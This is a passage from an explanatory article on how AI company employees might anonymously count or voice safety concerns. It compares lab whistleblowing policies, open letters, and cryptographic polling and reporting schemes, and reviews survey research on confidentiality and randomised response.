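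Agreements can discourage people even if a company may be unable to enforce them. Bullock and Arnold write that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested shares. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A participant who remembers this might reasonably object to someone else publishing the count, so the group should decide before the poll who will receive it.

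### The labs' own policies

The labs' whistleblowing policies deal with reports from individuals. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy. Anthropic followed with one that covers failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy. In AIWI's comparison, OpenAI's was the most comprehensive public commitment, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs.

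The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies on several measures, and the highest score shown here is 10. The scores date from November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People the policy protects | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the policy | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
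| Information about outside reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The first three averages are almost the same, but the policies had different weaknesses. OpenAI's was easy to find but covered relatively few kinds of people, while Anthropic's covered many more but was not public. Meta scored 8 for ease of access even though AIWI counted its policy as unpublished, so AIWI and the organisation that gave the scores were probably judging different documents or using different standards.

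Anthropic lists three main channels for safety concerns and promises confidentiality, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). *Transformer* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Staff could send a poll's result to these channels, but they offer only confidentiality, not anonymity.

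AIWI has asked companies to publish statistics on how often staff use their internal channels and what happens next. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI had contacted the company and asked its employees whether they supported better internal channels. Koch said AIWI was still comfortable with its legal position. An outside group offering to run a poll for lab staff might have to prepare for a similar letter.

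### Why companies want to know who is speaking

Companies have serious reasons to control what information gets out. The engineer charged over the hidden recorder had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI calls itself one of the most targeted organisations in the world. Some of its staff had complained for years that it protected its technology too little, because anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company said it dismissed the three in October 2026 for that reason.

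The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. This objection applies much less to a poll, because it reveals only a count and any information in the question. A document given to a reporter may contain code or test results.

Named and confidential reports help the company because an investigator can ask when something happened, look at the evidence, correct a misunderstanding and protect the person who raised the problem. Anonymous channels can allow some of this if they let people reply, as SB 53's monthly updates more or less require. After a DC-net poll, a lab could at least ask everyone on the roster to explain their views through its existing channels, without requiring anyone to reveal their answer.

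## Which other ways of counting could lab staff use?

In 2026, AI company employees published two open letters that people could sign without showing their names. Each letter produced a public count of staff who supported its position, without using a DC-net.

### Letters with anonymous signers

Employees of Google and OpenAI launched the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" in February, while Anthropic was resisting demands from the US Department of War. The letter urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. An early report, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, gave more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signers had made their names public. By March nearly 900 people had signed,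 according to Fortune (2026).

Anonymous signers still had to identify themselves to one organiser, who checked that they worked at Google or OpenAI. The organisers promised to delete these details within 24 hours. They also disclosed finding a false signature and some duplicates.

This made the signers' identities confidential rather than anonymous. Signers couldn't check that the organiser had deleted everything, and a copy might survive in an inbox or a form provider's backups. Still, a company or a court would find it much harder to get a list that exists for one day than one kept for years. After deletion, an organiser who keeps no record of who has signed can't tell whether a new anonymous signer is a duplicate.

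The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to The Decoder, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it.

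The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It contains 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 are listed only as "Anonymous" with their employer. Anthropic had the most signers, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later reported a total of 1,324 signers.

Almost a quarter of the first day's signers therefore hid their names on a letter that two of the main employers supported. The share was about twice as high for "We Will Not Be Divided", which put pressure on the signers' own bosses and opposed a government department. The difference is consistent with people hiding their names when signing feels risky, but it is weak evidence because the two letters also drew signers from different companies.

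Neither total shows how common a view is, because a letter counts only the people who sign it. The count doesn't separate people who read the letter and disagreed from people who never saw it. Without knowing how many Anthropic employees had the chance to sign, readers can't tell what share of them the 533 signatures represent. Signers may also disagree with each other. The Decoder points to the personal comments under the July letter, in which Joshua Achiam of OpenAI admits to not knowing what form the tools should take and Danny Sawyer of Google calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult.

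Open signatures also leave anonymous signers with fewer people to hide among. If three of the five researchers who want a delay sign a letter by name and the other two sign anonymously, management can look for those two among thirteen people instead of sixteen.

### A survey without logins

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tries to avoid holding the names of people who take its survey. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what would stop them from raising a concern, which channels they know about and how their companies evaluate concerns. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and plans to publish a report.

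An anonymous survey has trouble keeping outsiders out. AIWI plans to rely on how it recruits people, trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and a search for contradictory responses afterwards. These checks may catch a careless impostor, but they would do much less to stop a real employee from answering three times on three devices, or a company from asking a few loyal staff to fill in the survey.

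The checks also seem to conflict with AIWI's privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says in its explanation of the checks that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may only mean harmless information, such as how long someone spent on a page, but respondents have no way of finding out.

An earlier survey by the same organisation did produce some figures, which the host Nathan Labenz summarised in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Most of the lab insiders who responded didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. No respondent was confident that regulators would understand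 their concerns and be able to act on them. Labenz didn't say how many people responded when he gave these figures. The unanimous answer about regulators suggests a small sample, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues.

Several cryptographic methods that don't use a DC-net can reduce this conflict between checking people and keeping them anonymous. They suit different purposes.

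### Reports that stay sealed until others match

Threshold release keeps each report sealed until a set number of people have reported the same thing. Callisto, an American non-profit, developed it for survivors of sexual assault at universities, many of whom would come forward only if they knew that somebody else had accused the same person. Anjana Rajan and colleagues published a cryptographic version in 2018. Like Shamir's secret sharing, it uses the fact that two points determine a line, but the people who hold the points never have to meet.

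For a lab, the method might work like this:

1. A researcher enters a label for the concern, such as "delay Model Z". Callisto's users enter something that identifies the attacker.
2. A server helps the researcher's device turn the label into random-looking numbers, without seeing the label. The same label always gives the same numbers, but outsiders can't test likely labels without the server's help.
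3. These numbers define a line, and the line's value at *x* = 0 is a key. The researcher locks the report with it.
4. The researcher submits the locked report with one point on the line. A second layer of encryption ensures that only a chosen recipient, such as a lawyer, can open the package.

Suppose the label gives the line 4 + 3*x* modulo 17, so the key is 4. A submits the point at *x* = 2, where the line's value is 10, and B later submits the point at *x* = 5, where the value is 19, or 2 modulo 17. The recipient can now work out the line from the two points and open both reports with the key. Each person's position on the line comes from their verified identity, so A can't supply both points by reporting twice.

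WhoToo, which Benjamin Kuykendall, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin proposed in 2019, spreads the work among several servers and gives the accused more privacy too. It can also trace people who make false accusations. Tracing makes sense when an accusation could ruin somebody's life, but researchers who want to delay a release might not like a system that can identify them.

Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built a more general version with Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers come forward together. In their Rendezvous Protocol, an employee tags a report with a company and a type of issue. "AI safety" is one of the Applied Social Media Lab's examples. The employee's device encrypts the report for a recipient such as Psst or a journalist, splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough reports with the same tags have arrived,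 each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who needs fragments from a quorum of servers to reassemble a report.

Nora Trapp, an engineer who worked on the protocol, explains that if one server withholds its fragment, forges it or releases it early, the report stays secret and the recipient can identify that server. Even a quorum of dishonest servers would get only an encrypted report, because the recipient holds the key. Reading a report early would therefore require both the servers and the recipient. The lab has released a working prototype and a white paper.

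The tags are probably the weakest part. Two people at the same company who report "AI safety" may have different worries, and the match would still open both reports. Narrower tags would prevent this, but then two people with the same worry might describe it differently and never match. A group can avoid the problem by agreeing on an exact question beforehand, though it then has most of what it needs to run a poll.

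An employer might also file fake reports to trigger a release. If the threshold is five and one employee has filed a real report, four fakes would release it. The report would go to the chosen lawyer or journalist, not the employer, so the damage would be limited, but the employee would lose the protection of reporting alongside four others.

Unlike a count, threshold release can hide objections until enough people make them. If only one of the sixteen researchers wants to delay the release, a DC-net publishes a total of 1, and management may wonder who objected. With threshold release, the report stays sealed, and outsiders don't learn that it exists. If five people object and the threshold is five, the recipient gets their explanations and possibly their names, but if the threshold is six, the recipient gets nothing, even though almost a third of the team objected. Sealed reports don't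 expire automatically, so the group should decide when the servers must delete them.

*SeCritMass* (2024) applies the same idea to petitions. All signatures stay anonymous until the petition reaches its threshold, and then anyone can decrypt the full list of names. This could help staff who would sign a public letter as long as they weren't among the first. It doesn't suit people who want to stay anonymous even after the threshold is reached, and the paper contrasts its system with electronic voting for this reason.

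### Proving that you work there

Anyone who runs a threshold system or a survey for staff at several labs needs to know that the respondents work at one of those labs. Trapp describes three ways for respondents to prove this without giving their names.

One method uses the company's own network. Large organisations have well-known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can detect when a visitor connects from inside one. To hide the visit from the company, the employee's browser appears to connect to an ordinary website, and an instruction inside the encrypted connection redirects the request to the verification server. The server then issues a signed token as evidence that an anonymous person was recently on that company's network. Guests and contractors may also be able to get a token, and the redirection won't hide the visit if the laptop has software that records the screen.

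Another method relies on sites such as LinkedIn that have already verified a person's work email address. A browser extension produces a cryptographic proof of what the site displayed, with the person's name and full address blacked out. This also works for former employees, as long as they verified the address before they left.

One method starts with a random shopping list. The employee emails the list from a work address to a personal one, which people do all the time. The company's mail server automatically adds a signature that lets recipients detect forged email. The employee then uploads the message, and the verification server checks the signature and the shopping list. But the company may keep a copy of every message, so it could find the sender if it ever obtained the list. The company also controls the signing key, so it could create as many fake employees as it wanted.

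These methods show that a person belongs to an organisation, but not that two proofs come from two people. Someone who connects to the office network on Monday and Tuesday could presumably get two tokens. Trapp expects the lawyers or journalists who read the reports to filter out spurious ones, which seems reasonable for detailed disclosures. Nobody can filter a bare yes that way, so a count needs a stricter rule to stop one person from being counted twice.

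### Signatures that hide the signer

A petition that uses *linkable ring signatures* can keep its signers' identities permanently secret and still show that no one has signed twice. As in the Open Vote Network, each of the sixteen researchers publishes a public key, *g*^*x*, where *x* is that person's secret number. To sign, a researcher proves that they know the secret number for one of the sixteen keys without revealing which one. The proof extends the either/or proof for a hidden 0 or 1 from two options to sixteen.

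The researcher also publishes a tag, *h*^*x*, where *h* is a number the group has fixed for this question, and proves that the tag and the key contain the same secret. In the small example with *g* = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, A's secret was 2 and A's public key was 4. If *h* is 3, A's tag is 9. If A signs twice, the 9 appears twice and the group counts it once. The next question uses a different *h*, such as 6, so A's tag is 36, which is 13 modulo 23. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without A's secret can tell that the two tags belong together or that either belongs to A.

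Five people who want a delay would leave five signatures with five different tags. The others don't have to do anything, so a missing person can't spoil the result. But readers can't tell how many of the others didn't want a delay and how many were absent, which is also true of an open letter.

The cryptocurrency Monero has used signatures of this kind to hide which of several possible payers made a payment. A 2025 proposal for "sharp anonymous multisignatures" has the same purpose as the petition, since the finished signature reveals how many members of a group signed but not which ones.

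The secrecy is only computational, so if someone breaks the cryptography in ten years, they could recover *x* from A's public key, calculate A's tag and look for it among the old signatures. Anyone who copies the secret from A's laptop could do the same, so participants should destroy their secrets afterwards.

Signers also need to post their signatures without revealing where they came from. A ring signature sent from A's home internet address identifies A, even if the cryptography is sound. Signers would have to use Tor, a network that hides a message's origin by passing it through several relays, and avoid posting when only one of them could be awake. Participants in a DC-net don't need to hide where their messages come from, because everyone publishes a masked output under their own name.

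### One ticket each

Credential-based surveys give every eligible person one ticket, which they can use without revealing whose it is. The simplest version uses *blind signatures*, which Chaum also invented, in the early 1980s. The organiser signs each ticket without seeing it, as if signing the outside of an envelope that holds the ticket and a sheet of carbon paper.

Suppose the organiser publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. The organiser signs a number by raising it to the seventh power modulo 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the third power modulo 33, which gives back the original number. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

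1. A picks the ticket number 5 and a random blinding number, 2. A sends the organiser 5 × 2^3 = 40, which is 7 modulo 33.
2. The organiser checks that A is on the roster and hasn't had a ticket yet, signs the 7 and returns 7^7, which is 28 modulo 33.
3. A divides by the blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. A later sends the ticket, the signature and an answer over an anonymous connection. Anyone can check that 14^3 = 2,744, which is 5 modulo 33.

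The organiser has seen only 7 and 28, and can't connect them with 5 and 14. Every other valid ticket would also fit the 7 with a different blinding number, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help. If A uses the ticket again, the organiser sees the number 5 a second time and rejects the ticket.

Apple devices use blind-signed tokens to show websites that they are genuine without identifying their owners, so the technique works at a very large scale. In a poll, however, an organiser who holds the signing key could vote in place of people who don't answer. If three of the sixteen researchers never answered, the organiser could make three extra tickets and use them to vote. There would still be sixteen answers, and only the three absentees could tell that some were fake. Several organisers could share the key so that none of them can sign alone.

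With ANONIZE, which Susan Hohenberger, Steven Myers and colleagues presented in 2014, people don't need to collect a new ticket for every survey. Each person registers once and receives a credential tied to their identity and to a secret that only they know. A survey organiser publishes a list of eligible people, for example by email address, without contacting them first. Each respondent proves that their credential matches somebody on the list and attaches a tag that depends on their secret and the survey, so a second response would carry the same tag, as with the ring signature. The designers estimated that one workstation could handle a survey of a million people. Wispy is another system that admits each eligible person once.

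Tickets and credentials can carry any kind of answer, including written comments, though a comment's style or content may still give its author away. They can also hide who took part, which a DC-net can't. If everyone at the lab receives a credential on their first day, having one reveals nothing about their opinions, and nobody can tell who used it. That would protect researchers who fear that joining a voluntary poll would itself look suspicious. But they would have to trust their anonymous connection, which a DC-net doesn't need.

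### Splitting each answer between servers

Participants can also divide an answer into random pieces and send each piece to a different server. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh built Prio, which they published in 2017, on this method. With three servers and the four answers from the earlier example, the pieces might be:

| Participant | Answer | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
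| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum (modulo 5) | | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A picks the first two pieces, 3 and 4, at random and chooses the last so that all three add up to 1 modulo 5. Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The three sums total 7, which is 2 modulo 5, so two people said yes.

Two servers together can't read A's answer, because the third server's piece could be any number from 0 to 4. The arithmetic is the same as in a DC-net where everyone shares masks with three servers, except that Prio's participants give the servers their pieces in private and publish nothing. If D never answers, the servers leave D out of all three columns and still count the other answers.

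Someone could still enter a 5 or a −1. Prio prevents this with a check that the servers carry out together. If the modulus is prime, *x*(*x* − 1) is 0 only when the hidden answer *x* is 0 or 1. The servers can't multiply hidden numbers by adding up their pieces, so the participant also sends them pieces of extra numbers that describe the calculation. The servers test these at a random point and reject the answer if the test fails. An invalid answer has almost no chance of passing if the modulus is very large, so a real poll would need a modulus much larger than 5.

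Prio keeps the answers secret if one server is honest, as in a DC-net with servers, but all of its servers have to be honest for the total to be right. If server 3 publishes 2 instead of 3, the count falls from two to one and no participant can tell. Staff and management would therefore both want to know who runs each server. The servers also need to recognise eligible people, so they see who took part unless participants use tickets as well.

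Prio has been used more in practice than the other cryptographic methods for counting. Mozilla tested it for collecting statistics from its Firefox browser. Apple and Google used a version of it for the apps that warned people about contact with someone infected with COVID-19, with servers at the US National Institutes of Health and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group. But these organisations collected usage statistics rather than the opinions of employees who might fear for their jobs.

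### Slips in a box

Sixteen researchers who can meet to shuffle cards could also hold a secret ballot. Somebody prints sixteen yes slips and sixteen no slips on identical card, and each person takes one of each. Everyone folds both slips, then puts their answer in one box and the other slip in a second box. The group shakes the boxes and opens them in front of everybody.

If five people said yes, the first box contains five yes slips and eleven no slips, and the second contains the reverse. An extra slip would make one of the totals wrong. Nobody has to subtract modulo 17, and a participant can't enter a −1. The slips contain no secrets that could identify anyone later, unless somebody has marked them. To guard against that, the group should let people swap slips at random and burn them all afterwards.

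A DC-net has some advantages over the boxes. Its participants can exchange masks weeks before a poll and then answer from different cities, and people who weren't there can add up the published outputs themselves. With a box, anyone outside the room has to take the group's word for what was in it. Management might not accept that, but with a basic DC-net it would also have to trust that nobody in the group had entered a 3.

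### Which method suits which group?

| Method | Who could uncover an answer | If someone never answers | Double answers | Written text | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with a trusted organiser | The organiser | Looks like a no | The organiser has to spot them | Yes | Two large letters by AI staff in 2026 |
| Web survey without logins | The organiser or host, if they record more than they promise | No effect on other answers | Hard to prevent | Yes | AIWI's survey of lab staff |
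| Slips in a box | Anyone who marks the slips or films them | No effect on other answers | The number of slips reveals them | Possible, but handwriting is a risk | Common in small groups |
| Threshold release | In the Rendezvous Protocol, a quorum of servers together with the recipient | Reports may stay sealed | Depends on how people prove who they are | Yes | Callisto at universities; Rendezvous as a prototype |
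| Anonymous signatures | Anyone who traces the connection or gets the signer's secret | Looks like a no | Repeated tags reveal them | Yes | Monero payments |
| Tickets or credentials | Anyone who traces the connection | Leaves room for a dishonest organiser to vote instead | Repeated tickets or tags reveal them | Yes | Apple's tokens; ANONIZE as a research system |
| Split-server count | All the servers together | No effect on other answers | The servers check identities | Only fixed options | Firefox and COVID-19 apps |
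| DC-net count | All fifteen colleagues, if every pair shares a mask | No total without a recovery method | Only proofs can rule them out | Only fixed options | No known poll at a lab |

The boxes are probably the best choice for a small team in one place. They take a few minutes, limit everyone to one answer, and are easy to understand without knowing modular arithmetic. A DC-net is more useful if the team works in several cities or wants to repeat such polls without meeting each time. The Open Vote Network is probably the easiest version to run remotely, because it needs only a shared page and includes the proofs, but its secrecy may not last.

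For a whole lab, a split-server count seems the best choice. People can answer once and leave, and the count still works if a few hundred don't take part. Secure aggregation can also cope with absentees, but most participants must come back for a final round. The lab could run one server, staff could choose an outside organisation to run another, and both sides could agree on who runs a third. If many people fear being seen to take part, the lab could give every employee a credential and let them answer through Tor. That would take more preparation and require a lot of effort from staff for a yes-or-no answer.

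Counting staff across several labs is harder, because no one has a list of everybody who is eligible, and the companies are unlikely to hand over their staff directories. An outside organisation would have to verify people and give each of them only one ticket. To check for duplicates, several independent servers could together scramble each person's email address with a shared secret key, much as Callisto's server does with labels. Without a secret key, anyone with a list of employees could scramble every address on it and compare the results with the stored ones. Nobody is known to have set this up for AI staff. Until someone does, a letter with a careful organiser is the most practical way to gather signatures across companies, and threshold release is better for people who have evidence to share and don't want to be the only one.

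## What could an anonymous count tell the people who decide?

An anonymous count is worth running only if people answer it differently than they would under their own names. Economists tested a similar idea in two Bangladeshi garment factories.

### The garment workers

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 phone survey of 2,245 employees of a large clothing manufacturer, conducted outside working hours. Senior management wanted to know how supervisors treated their workers. Interviewers asked workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

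The economists randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some workers answered yes or no. Others answered under "hard garbling", in which the survey system kept every yes but changed one in five noes to a yes. Interviewers explained this beforehand. A supervisor who got hold of the records couldn't tell whether a worker marked "yes" had really complained.

The noise hides individual answers, but the economists could still estimate how many people had meant yes. If a share *r* of workers mean yes, the system records a yes for *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) of them. Subtracting 0.2 from the recorded share and dividing by 0.8 gives *r*. If the system recorded a yes for 26% of workers, for example, about 7.5% meant it.

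| | Yes when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

Interviewers had promised confidentiality to everyone, including the workers who answered directly, so garbling elicited answers that the promise alone had not. Some interviewers also chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither step had a clear effect alone, though both may have helped when combined with garbling.

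The factories' own complaint channels picked up even less. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that management would have learned of threats against 3.7% of workers that way, compared with 13.5% who reported threats under garbling.

The economists couldn't confirm that all the extra complaints were true, because nobody had an independent record of who had been harassed. Some workers might have said yes because the procedure confused them, so the interviewers asked two questions to check that they understood it. About 9% of the garbling group got at least one wrong. When the economists treated those workers' answers as noes, the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Everyone also answered one sensitive question directly, about whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that garbling hadn't simply made people more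 willing to complain.

Interviewers told the garbling group that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that workers were responding to this reassurance rather than to the odds. The economists suggest a follow-up trial that uses the same script but records only one answer in a hundred as an automatic yes. If that worked just as well, the reassurance would matter more than the odds.

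AI researchers would be giving an opinion about a product, not describing their own mistreatment, and most could find another job far more easily than a garment worker. Some already object under their own names. These differences suggest a smaller effect. However, the garment workers still had to tell an interviewer the truth, whereas nobody hears a participant's answer in a DC-net, and lab researchers are better able to check how the protection works. The trial makes it plausible that some lab staff would answer differently, but it can't show how many. In a group of sixteen, an increase of five percentage points would be less than one extra yes.

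### When noise backfires

Hard garbling is related to randomised response, in which people scramble their own answers with coins or dice. Boudreau and colleagues had the survey system add the noise instead, because respondents often refuse to say yes when the dice roll requires it. If everyone refuses, a person who does say yes can no longer plausibly claim that the dice roll required it.

Randomised response has had mixed results in studies that compare answers with the truth. Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better* cites a review of studies published up to 2000, which found that randomised response produced more accurate answers than direct questions on average, though results varied widely. Newer online studies have mostly been disappointing.

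Höglinger and Jann ran their own test with 6,505 people recruited online. Participants played one of two dice games in which they could cheat to win two dollars, then answered a question about whether they had cheated. The researchers could see who had cheated in one game, and could work out the share of cheaters in the other from the laws of chance.

Two common versions of randomised response did no better than asking directly. A newer version, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, and people say only whether their two answers are the same. It got more cheats to admit to cheating, but it also produced more false confessions, and overall it did no better than a direct question either.

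False confessions can make a method look successful, because researchers usually take a higher rate of admissions as a sign of honesty. *Pouring water into wine* points out that confused people may tick a box at random. In the crosswise model, random ticking pulls the estimate towards 50%, so confusion raises the estimate for a rare behaviour and can be mistaken for honesty. The garment trial also relied on higher numbers, although its method didn't use dice and most of its respondents passed the comprehension check.

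Noise can also make people hide more. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which respondents worried that an innocent answer would look like an admission. Some estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative. This can happen with the two-coin method for sixteen researchers. Even if nobody wants a delay, the coins should make about four people raise their hands. If only two do, because the others want to avoid suspicion, the formula gives 2 × 2 − 8 = −4 people in favour of a delay. In the experiments, the problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the question merely presented it that way.

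Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), who studied why surveys overestimate how many people vote, questioned whether randomised response "has ever worked properly".

Most of these failures come from noise, which an exact count doesn't need. People can still get confused, and anyone who adds a mask instead of subtracting it will make the total wrong. A practice round with its own masks, in which all sixteen people enter a 1, would catch this mistake because the total should be 16.

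### Can too much protection worry people?

People may also wonder why a poll needs such elaborate secrecy. Singer's *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation* describes experiments on harmless surveys, such as one about student life. Some people received no promise of confidentiality or a one-sentence promise, while others received a long promise and a copy of Germany's data protection law. The long promise made people less willing to take part. Students who read it were more likely to expect threatening questions and to think their answers would fall into the wrong hands.

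The pattern is different for sensitive topics. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer and colleagues reviewed 64 experiments and found that strong assurances of confidentiality improved responses in about three-quarters of those on sensitive subjects and about a third of those on harmless ones. The benefit for sensitive data was statistically significant but small.

Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022), in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, found something similar among shoppers. Formal privacy notices lowered their trust in a company and their interest in buying, even when the notices stressed real protections. Bulletproof glass in a shop can have the same effect, because it makes customers think about being shot. The notices didn't have this effect when people already distrusted the company or when the company added signs of goodwill.

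Strong protection would probably help more than it hurt for a question as sensitive as whether to delay a release, but the effect may depend on the lab. If staff trust their managers, a colleague who arrives with numbered cards and a talk about collusion could make an ordinary disagreement seem dangerous. The cards are unlikely to add to the fear in a lab where people already worry about losing their jobs.

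In a national survey that Singer ran in the 1970s, asking people to sign a consent form cut the response rate by about seven percentage points. DC-net participants publish a number under their own names, which may likewise deter some of them even if they accept that the number reveals nothing.

In later experiments, telling people the exact risk that someone would link their names to their answers usually made no difference to their willingness to take part, but it did when the description also included the harm that might follow. Lab staff who have read about the October dismissals at OpenAI can already picture such a harm. But the benefits people expected for themselves or others explained far more of their willingness than the risks did. An organiser should therefore probably explain the protection in a few sentences, offer the details to anyone who wants them, and spend more time on who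 will receive the count and what they have agreed to do with it.

### What silent colleagues learn

The people who take part in a count also learn from it. Suppose five of the sixteen researchers want to delay a release, but each would say so openly only if four others did too. Before the poll, all five keep quiet, and each may mistake the others' silence for agreement with the release.

The DC-net then publishes a total of 5. Each of the five subtracts their own answer and learns that four colleagues agree with them. That isn't quite enough for A to speak, because A will speak only if B and the others are going to, and B will speak only if B has seen the total too. If an organiser had emailed the total to each person privately, A would know that four others agreed but not whether they had seen the total too, so all five might stay silent.

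If sixteen people instead add up the outputs together on a whiteboard, everyone sees the 5, everyone sees that the others see it, and everyone knows that the others know this. Philosophers and economists call this *common knowledge*. It can get people to act together when the same information, learned privately, would not.

The outcome in this example depends on the exact total. If it were 4, each objector would learn that they had only three allies, and all four would stay silent because they now knew they were too few.

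Even if the total is 5, the objectors don't know one another's names, so somebody has to speak first. Some may also agree that a release should wait but be unwilling to say so in front of the chief executive. The group could then ask the same people, "Would you sign a statement under your own name if at least four others did?" If five or more say yes, a threshold system could collect the signatures and reveal them all at once. One of the yes answers might still have come from someone who only wanted the others to identify themselves, and no proof can detect that.

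For a board of directors, the main benefit of an anonymous count is that it can show that several people share a concern. Executives can blame one person's warning on temperament or a grudge, but that is harder when five out of sixteen staff report the same concern.

A total can even change what an organisation decides to do. At the garment company, about 72% of teams had at least one worker who reported threats, so management could see without any names that it had more than a few bad supervisors. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the economists told senior management that firing every offending manager would be very costly, and that changing their behaviour might be cheaper.

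### What a count leaves out

A board that receives a count of "5 of 16" doesn't know what the five are worried about or whether they formed their views independently. They might have five different concerns, or they might all have read the same memo. If each of them had independently judged the model, with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be 1 in 100,000. It would be 1 in 10 if they had all relied on one test result that had a 10% chance of being wrong.

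A count also gives everybody's opinion the same weight. The three people who said yes may be the ones who tested the model for dangerous abilities, while most of the eleven who said no have only used it to fix code. A board might be reassured by the eleven noes even though most came from people who haven't seen the evidence.

Nobody can ask the five what they meant. The garment trial had the same problem. When workers reported harassment in response to a direct question, interviewers asked whether they had also complained through a factory channel. They couldn't ask this in the garbling group, because the question would have revealed who had really said yes.

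Following up with named staff can fill these gaps, and it may show that a lone objector has found something everyone else missed. One such well-documented report should worry a board more than five unexplained yeses. But follow-up also lets an organisation talk people out of their answers, and Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether staff corrected a mistake or were persuaded to change their answers.

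The two work better in sequence. If the group publishes the anonymous total first, later conversations can explain it but can't replace it.

### Writing the question

Because nobody can clear up misunderstandings afterwards, the question needs more precise wording than one in an ordinary survey. "Should this release be delayed?" would be too vague for a real poll. One researcher might imagine a delay of two days and another six months. Some might think "release" includes giving the model to a few trusted partners.

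A better question names the model, the date and the plan: "Should the company make Model Z available to the public on 15 December, with the safeguards in the plan dated 1 December?" The answers could be:

- yes
- only after the remaining cybersecurity tests are finished
- no, even if those tests go well
- I don't know enough to say

Each option needs its own count. To rule out cheating, each participant would have to prove that they entered a 1 for exactly one option and a 0 for the rest.

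Questions about risk need options at the low end of the scale, as METR told Anthropic. Suppose the sixteen estimate the chance that a release will lead to a serious cyberattack within a year. Four say below 1%, seven say between 1% and 10%, four say between 10% and 50%, and one says above 50%. A poll that asked only whether an attack was more likely than not would have produced one yes out of sixteen. The poll with more options shows that five people put the chance above 10%, which would be alarming for a product launch.

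Extra options can also separate opinions by experience. The group could split each answer in two, one for people who have worked with the model's test results and one for people who haven't. This doubles the number of counts. Like any breakdown, it is safer with a hundred people than with sixteen.

The question and the invitation should both treat the possible answers evenly. An organiser who writes "given the serious problems with Model Z" will get a number that management can dismiss. It may help to have a supporter and an opponent of the release draft the wording together. They could then ask a few colleagues who aren't on the roster to explain the question in their own words. Boudreau and colleagues used focus groups and trial runs before their survey, and interviewers explained the right answers to the comprehension questions before asking about harassment. A lab group could discuss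 what the question means just as openly, as long as nobody says how they will answer.

Outsiders could help draft the questions. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested in a comment that outside researchers write the survey they would like lab leaders to give their engineers, since the leaders may lack the time to work out what to ask. The questions need to be chosen carefully. According to another comment, asking what fraction of the work AI does is nearly useless, because having AI changes which work a company takes on.

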